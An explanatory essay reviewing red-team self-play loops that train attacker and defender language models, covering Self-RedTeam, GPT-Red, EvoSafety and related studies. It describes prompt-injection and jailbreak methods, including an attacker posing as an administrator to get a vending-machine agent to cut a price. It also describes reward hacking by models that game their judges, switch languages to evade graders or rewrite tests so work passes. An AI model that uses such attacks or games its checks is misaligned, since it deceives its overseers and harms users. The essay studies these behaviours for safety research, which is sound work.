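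After this training, both agents accepted without the log in 1 percent of episodes, and success on their own tasks was nearly unchanged at 86.5 percent. The agents still received the misleading points and feedback during the game. When its partner was untrained, a trained agent accepted without the log in 8.5 percent of its verdicts, compared with 72.5 percent for an untrained agent in the same position.

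However, the agent earns the new reward for receiving a log, whether or not it examines it. At p = 0.87, an agent that waits for the log and then accepts without reading it has an expected reward of 0.87 − 0.13 = 0.74, which is most of the maximum. In a version of the game where the agents could send complete logs, the published figures imply that trained reviewers accepted faulty work in about 7.5 percent of their verdicts, compared with about 9.1 percent before training. Since about 14 percent of the work was faulty, the trained reviewers still approved roughly half of the faulty work.

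## Red-team loops for language models

Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses before a real attacker does. People used to write most of the attacks on language models by hand. Several groups now train one model to attack and another to defend, with a third model as judge. This loop relies on all five premises. The defender faces an opponent that responds to it, the attacker has to search through every possible message, and developers hope that what the defender learns will also stop attacks it has never seen. Training also has to converge, and the attacker and defender have to stay opposed even though the judge makes mistakes.

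In a jailbreak, a user tries to talk the model into giving help that its developers have forbidden. In a prompt injection, someone inserts text meant to override instructions from a higher authority. For example, a stranger might send an email instructing an AI assistant to forward its owner's files.

### Why the defender also has to be helpful

In the simplest version of the loop, the attacker rewrites a forbidden request, the defender answers it, and the judge decides whether the answer is harmful. Training then makes successful attacks and safe answers more common. The defender can easily win by refusing everything.

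*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes Self-RedTeam, a method first released in June 2025 that removes the benefit of this strategy. One model plays both attacker and defender. It starts from 26,000 requests, half of them harmful and half harmless but similar-looking. The attacker disguises the harmful ones and makes the harmless ones look suspicious.

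The judge decides whether the request is harmful, whether the answer is harmful and whether the defender refused. The defender gains or loses reward for the harmfulness of its answer, and again for refusing or not refusing when it should. If each part is worth one point, the scores are:

| Request | Defender's answer | Harm | Refusal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Refuses | +1 | +1 | 2 |
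| Harmful | Gives harmful help | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| Harmless | Refuses | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Harmless | Helps | +1 | +1 | 2 |

The attacker gets the negative of the defender's total, so it also gains by provoking needless refusals. If every request were harmful, a defender that refused everything would average the full 2 points. When half the requests are harmless, it averages only 1, while a defender that can tell the two kinds apart still averages 2. The attacker could change this mix by turning harmless requests into harmful ones, so it earns an extra reward for keeping the original intent.

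### A theorem about safe answers

Self-RedTeam comes with a theorem about a simplified version of its game. The judge scores each answer, giving −1 if it is unsafe, 0 if it is a refusal, and 0 or more if it is any other safe answer. The attacker tries to lower the average score r, and the defender tries to raise it. Liu and colleagues proved that if the two sides reach an equilibrium in which the defender uses the strategy π\*, then

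$$r\big(y,\pi^*(y)\big)\ \ge\ 0\quad\text{for every prompt } y$$

The defender therefore never gives an unsafe answer, even to prompts that the attacker doesn't use. The proof is by contradiction:

1. Suppose some prompt gets an unsafe answer. An attacker that always sent this prompt would bring the average score down to −1.
2. At an equilibrium the attacker can't do better by changing its strategy, so the average must already be −1.
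3. The defender could then raise the average to 0 by refusing everything. But at an equilibrium the defender can't do better by changing either.

The theorem describes an equilibrium and doesn't show that training reaches it, so it assumes premise 4. "Unsafe" means unsafe according to the judge, so if the judge doesn't flag some kind of harmful advice, the defender can give that advice at equilibrium.

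The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the model will be useful. Suppose the attacker always sends a request that is best refused, and the defender refuses everything. The average score is 0 and neither side can do better by changing only its own strategy, so this is also an equilibrium.

Penalties for refusing harmless requests remove this equilibrium but complicate the proof. Liu and colleagues treat the additional requirements as limits on the strategies each side may use, and they state that the guarantee still applies unchanged. But one of these limits prevents the defender from refusing harmless requests, and step 3 relies on a defender that refuses them. To repair the proof, they would have to show that the defender can always refuse the harmful requests while answering every harmless one safely.

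### Results on standard tests

Training with Self-RedTeam made all five of the models that Liu and colleagues tested safer on most measures. For a 14-billion-parameter model, the success rate of attacks from a collection called WildJailbreak fell from 74.2 to 37.2 percent. Training the same model only as a defender, on fixed attacks, lowered the rate to 50.5 percent, almost two thirds of that reduction. On DAN, a collection of jailbreaks that people had shared online, training on fixed attacks worked about as well as Self-RedTeam, with final success rates of 10.4 and 10.6 percent respectively.

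In *Learning to Attack and Defend* (June 2026), Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues trained separate attacker and defender models in turn, ten steps at a time. They used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), in which a model writes several responses to the same request and training shifts it towards those that score above the group's average. The judge scored the defender for safety on harmful requests and for helpfulness on harmless ones. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded against a 7-billion-parameter defender on four standard tests.

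| Training | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN | WildGuardTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8 | 85.9 | 39.3 | 23.7 |
| Self-RedTeam | 16.8 | 41.1 | 36.6 | 22.0 |
| GRPO, 7-billion-parameter attacker | 8.1 | 31.7 | 25.7 | 2.0 |
| GRPO, 14-billion-parameter attacker | 4.7 | 21.2 | 24.0 | 1.7 |

The comparison with Self-RedTeam is weak because Bullwinkel and colleagues took those figures from another team's paper. Self-RedTeam's developers report that it cut the attack success rate on DAN from 39.0 to 22.2 percent for the same starting model.

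Training against the larger attacker produced a safer defender, which fits the view of Amodei and colleagues that the checking agent must be more powerful than the learner. However, some of the extra safety may have come from refusing more often. The untrained model complied with 99.2 percent of harmless WildJailbreak requests that resemble harmful ones, compared with 95.6 percent for the defender trained against the smaller attacker and 88.8 percent for the one trained against the larger attacker.

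When both models began untrained, the defender dominated because deflecting weak attacks is easier than discovering new ones, so Bullwinkel and colleagues first trained the attacker alone. Over three runs with this head start, WildJailbreak attacks succeeded 21.8 percent of the time on average, compared with 32.1 percent without it. The success rate without the head start had a standard deviation of 16.9 points, so three runs are too few to establish the size of the benefit.

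### GPT-Red

In July 2026, OpenAI described a much larger version of the loop. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, trained an attacker using about as much computation as the reinforcement learning behind a recent GPT-5 model. It mainly learned prompt injection against AI agents, which browse the web, read email and edit files. Each round has seven steps:

1. The software picks a task for a defender and one of several defender models.
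2. It chooses a place where an outsider could plausibly insert text, such as a search result, and gives the attacker a goal, such as making the defender leak simulated private data.
3. The attacker tries out drafts on the defender, studies the responses and submits a final attack.
4. Automatic checks decide whether the attack is valid. An invalid attack earns nothing.
5. The software inserts the attack, and the defender continues its task from that point.
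6. The attacker earns reward if it reaches its goal, and the defender earns reward for resisting and finishing the user's original task.
7. Reinforcement learning updates both models.

Like the harmless requests in Self-RedTeam, the reward for finishing the original task discourages excessive caution, since a defender that stops work whenever it finds something suspicious won't earn it.

The validity checks keep the attacker from winning in ways that no real outsider could. The attacker may alter only one tool result or a few unprivileged files, and it can't change the user's own instructions. Some checks also limit the length or format of an attack. A replacement image must still contain the facts the defender needs, so the attacker can't win by making the task impossible. In the jailbreak tasks, a filter rejects attacks that already contain the forbidden material and ask only for its translation.

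To test whether the attacker needs to learn, Wallace and colleagues trained a smaller GPT-5 model, the defender, against three attackers: a frozen model that followed written instructions, a frozen model that could also test its drafts on the defender, and a model trained along with the defender. Training against the third attacker improved the defender fastest and made it the most robust to attacks held out from training. This is good evidence for training the attacker, but it doesn't show that the attacker has to keep changing while the defender learns, because the experiment didn't include an attacker that was trained and then frozen.

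Training against a single defender often caused mode collapse, in which the attacker relied on a narrow class of attacks. Using several defenders reduced the problem. In one demonstration, Wallace and colleagues trained an attacker against nine frozen models, then tried each successful attack on the other eight. Many failed, so the attacker had learned to look for each model's particular weaknesses. The defenders never adapted, so this variety came from the differences between them.

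When the researchers paired saved versions of the attacker and defender from different stages of training, later attackers were almost always better than earlier ones at breaking every version of the defender. This suggests that the attacker kept improving rather than cycling through the same strategies. Its skill also carried over to systems it had not trained on. For example, it got an AI-run vending machine in OpenAI's office to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents by posing as a trusted administrator.

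### Independent attackers

In the last stage, OpenAI trained GPT-5.6, the most important product of the loop, on a set of attacks that GPT-Red had generated.

To make some of their tests hard, Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of one group of attacks and tested it on the stronger half. They also held out whole datasets and the entire field of software work. GPT-5.6 resisted more than 50 percent of the attacks in every held-out set, with a high of 89 percent. These results support premise 3, since some of what the model learned carried over to stronger attacks and unfamiliar tasks. Many attacks still worked, although label errors keep any model from scoring 100 percent on some tests.

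Another test repeated the scenarios of a 2025 public competition, with GPT-Red as the attacker. GPT-Red could try draft attacks on each model before submitting them, and its success rate against GPT-5.6 was below 4 percent. However, GPT-Red was not an independent attacker. It had supplied training data for GPT-5.6, whose defences may therefore work best against the kinds of attack GPT-Red tends to produce. It had also trained only against earlier models, so it had not learned GPT-5.6's weaknesses through training.

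Two tests used attacks that GPT-Red had not written. With one grading error corrected by hand, GPT-5.6 resisted all the attacks that human competitors had written in 2025. It also did better than GPT-5.1 on a collection of attacks from players of an online game. But people wrote both sets of attacks for other systems, and fixed tests like these tend to overstate robustness.

Wallace and colleagues do not report testing the finished GPT-5.6 against a new adversary trained to attack it. Such a test matters because newly trained adversaries could still beat KataGo after nine rounds of adversarial training.

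The defenders that Bullwinkel and colleagues trained were tested only on fixed collections of prompts. Self-RedTeam was tested against a more independent attacker, X-Teaming, an existing system that played no part in its training. X-Teaming plans a conversation over several turns and adjusts to the replies. The table gives the percentage of X-Teaming's attacks that succeeded.

| Model size (parameters) | Before training | After Self-RedTeam |
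|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 88 | 62 |
| 7 billion | 88 | 80 |
| 14 billion | 76 | 66 |

Self-RedTeam made the models harder to attack, but most X-Teaming attacks still succeeded. On the 7-billion-parameter model, the improvement was much larger against WildJailbreak's fixed attacks, whose success rate fell from 86.4 to 48.9 percent. X-Teaming adapts only within a conversation, so an attacker trained against the defender might succeed even more often.

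### Why attacks become alike

The attacker that Bullwinkel and colleagues trained ended up framing its requests in only a few ways, much as a GAN's generator can end up producing only a few kinds of image. One technique for varying its wording helped slightly but was hard to tune, and another left its main strategy unchanged. They suspect this narrowness explains why the defender was still weak against DAN jailbreaks, which are unlike the attacks it trained on.

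Attacks also became less varied in Tava's three earlier runs, but each run trained the attacker and defender together, so they couldn't show whether the changing defender was responsible. A follow-up, *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, November 2026), compared three runs that started from the same models and random seed. In the first, the defender trained after every second attacker update. In the second, the defender stayed frozen. The third trained both models but halved the attacker's learning rate, so that each update changed it less. The table shows how much the attacks for the same request differed in meaning, as a share of the difference before training.

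| Run | After 12 attacker updates | After 24 |
|---|---|---|
| Co-trained | 0.891 | 0.552 |
| Frozen defender | 0.496 | 0.519 |
| Co-trained, half the learning rate | 0.995 | 0.705 |

After 12 updates, an adapting defender seemed to keep the attacker's attacks varied. By 24 updates, the co-trained attacker had become almost as narrow as the one that faced a frozen defender, so adaptation delayed the narrowing but did not prevent it.

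Each set-up had only one run, so the length of the delay is uncertain. The co-trained and frozen runs had identical settings until the first defender update, yet their diversity scores already differed by 0.16 at that point. The earlier co-training runs also scored only 0.70 to 0.76 after 12 updates, so 0.891 may have been unusually high. The frozen run still scored well below all the co-trained runs. Tava had planned to analyse only the first 12 updates and decided to continue after seeing those results.

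The study examined six possible causes of the narrowing:

| Possible cause | What the runs showed |
|---|---|
| The defender learns to block attacks, leaving fewer that work | Not necessary, since attacks narrowed sooner against a frozen defender |
| Some attacks succeed more often even when the judge and defender stay fixed | Present in every run, but the reason is unknown |
| Rewarding success alone makes successful attacks more common | Fits all the records, but no experiment changed the reward |
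| Each update trains on a random selection of at most 512 attacks | Ruled out, because the selected attacks resembled the rest |
| A few very large updates push the attacker into a narrow range | Ruled out as the main cause, though they may have given the frozen run a head start |
| The measure of variety is misleading | Longer attacks account for part of the fall |

The second and third causes could work together. Late in the co-trained run, attacks with the most common opening succeeded 62 percent of the time and the others 52 percent. Even a small difference like this can have a large effect if training repeatedly favours the more successful attacks. Suppose one kind of attack succeeds 60 percent of the time and all the others 50 percent, and each update multiplies an attack's share by its success rate, then rescales the shares to total 100 percent. If the better kind starts at 10 percent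 of attacks, it reaches about 50 percent after 12 updates and 90 percent after 24. The defender then rarely trains against the other attacks, even though they still succeed half the time.

The co-trained run resembled this simple model. The most common opening appeared in 7 to 16 percent of attacks over updates 7 to 11 and in 83 to 88 percent over the last four updates. The model also suggests why several defenders help. If an attack that works well on one defender fails on another, no single kind of attack has an advantage against all of them.

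Self-RedTeam's results look more favourable to co-training. When Liu and colleagues trained an attacker against a fixed defender, it used a single tactic in 86.3 percent of its attacks, whereas with self-play no tactic exceeded 30 percent. They stopped training after 200 steps, so they may have seen only the delay that Tava found. But their attacker rewrote thousands of different requests, compared with 96 for Tava's, which could have kept its attacks varied for longer.

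Tava's defender is also a reason for caution about premise 3. By the eighth round, it had learned to prefer the safe response in every training example used to check it. Yet 57 to 65 percent of the attacker's new attacks still succeeded in the last few rounds, about the same rate as against the frozen defender. Each of the defender's updates was only about 12 steps, so more training might have helped.

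### Gaming the judge

The attacker's reward is also a proxy. Developers want attacks that reveal real weaknesses, but they reward attacks that a judge counts as successful. *Model-Agnostic Lifelong LLM Safety via Externalized Attack-Defense Co-Evolution* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, May 2026) reports an example from the development of EvoSafety, a red-team loop. When the attacker's reward depended only on whether a judge rated the resulting answer unsafe, the reward kept rising while the attacks lost the meaning of the original requests. One original request was for a person's social security number, but the attack that training eventually produced contained only rules for formatting a reply.

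Zhang and colleagues concluded that the attacker had learned the judge's quirks and was getting high scores even for attacks that didn't reliably produce a harmful answer. They now give the attacker the judge's score if its prompt is similar enough to the original request, and nothing otherwise. This stops the attacker from abandoning the request, but an attacker could still fool the judge with a prompt that stays on topic.

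A second judge can help detect whether an attacker is exploiting the judge used in training. Against GPT-5.1, EvoSafety's attacks succeeded 80.5 percent of the time according to its training judge and 59.5 percent according to GPT-4.1. X-Teaming, which had not trained against EvoSafety's judge, showed a similar gap, at 77.5 and 58.5 percent. The training judge may therefore be more likely than GPT-4.1 to call an answer harmful, so the gap alone doesn't prove that EvoSafety's attacker was still gaming its judge. The results for EvoSafety's defender are harder to interpret, because the judge that supplied its training reward also scored its tests.

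The attackers in OpenAI's experiments also exploited their graders. Wallace and colleagues describe using ambiguous cases as a common trick. In one example, the defender's instructions banned emojis and symbols, and the attacker asked for a reply in Chinese. The automatic grader counted an ordinary Chinese answer as a violation. If the defender trains on such cases, it loses reward for a good answer and may learn to avoid Chinese.

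Defenders can exploit a judge too. Bullwinkel and colleagues gave the defender no reward if more than 30 percent of the letters in its answer to an English request were non-Latin, because switching languages was an easy way to evade the judge. They also had to withhold reward from attackers that answered the harmful request themselves instead of getting the defender to do it.

There is better evidence that Self-RedTeam's improvement was real. Liu and colleagues trained one version with a different judge, and it still did well when the original judge scored it. The tests with adaptive attackers also used judges that were not used in training. Different judges may share some mistakes, but exploiting one of them is unlikely to explain the whole improvement.

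### Resisting attacks and exploiting rewards

A model could resist every hostile input and still exploit its own reward, for example by rewriting the test that grades its code. In a prompt injection, an outsider tries to make the model do something its developers don't want, but proxy exploitation can happen without an outsider. Nobody told the boat program to circle in the lagoon, and METR didn't ask o3 to redefine the test for equality.

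The attackers in these loops don't look for proxy exploitation. GPT-Red earned reward for goals such as leaking data, running untrusted code or deleting files. Its defenders earned reward for finishing their original tasks. If a task's check was flawed, a defender could earn that reward by cheating, and the attacker would earn no reward for exposing it. Better resistance to prompt injection is therefore weak evidence that a model has become less likely to exploit its own reward.

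Developers could build a loop that targets reward hacking. The attacker would write tasks meant to elicit cheating from the defender, and would be rewarded whenever the defender cheated. This is close to the reward agent that Amodei and colleagues proposed in 2016. But the judge would have to detect the cheating. This may be harder than detecting a jailbreak, which usually produces a harmful answer that the judge can read, because successful cheating may look exactly like good work.
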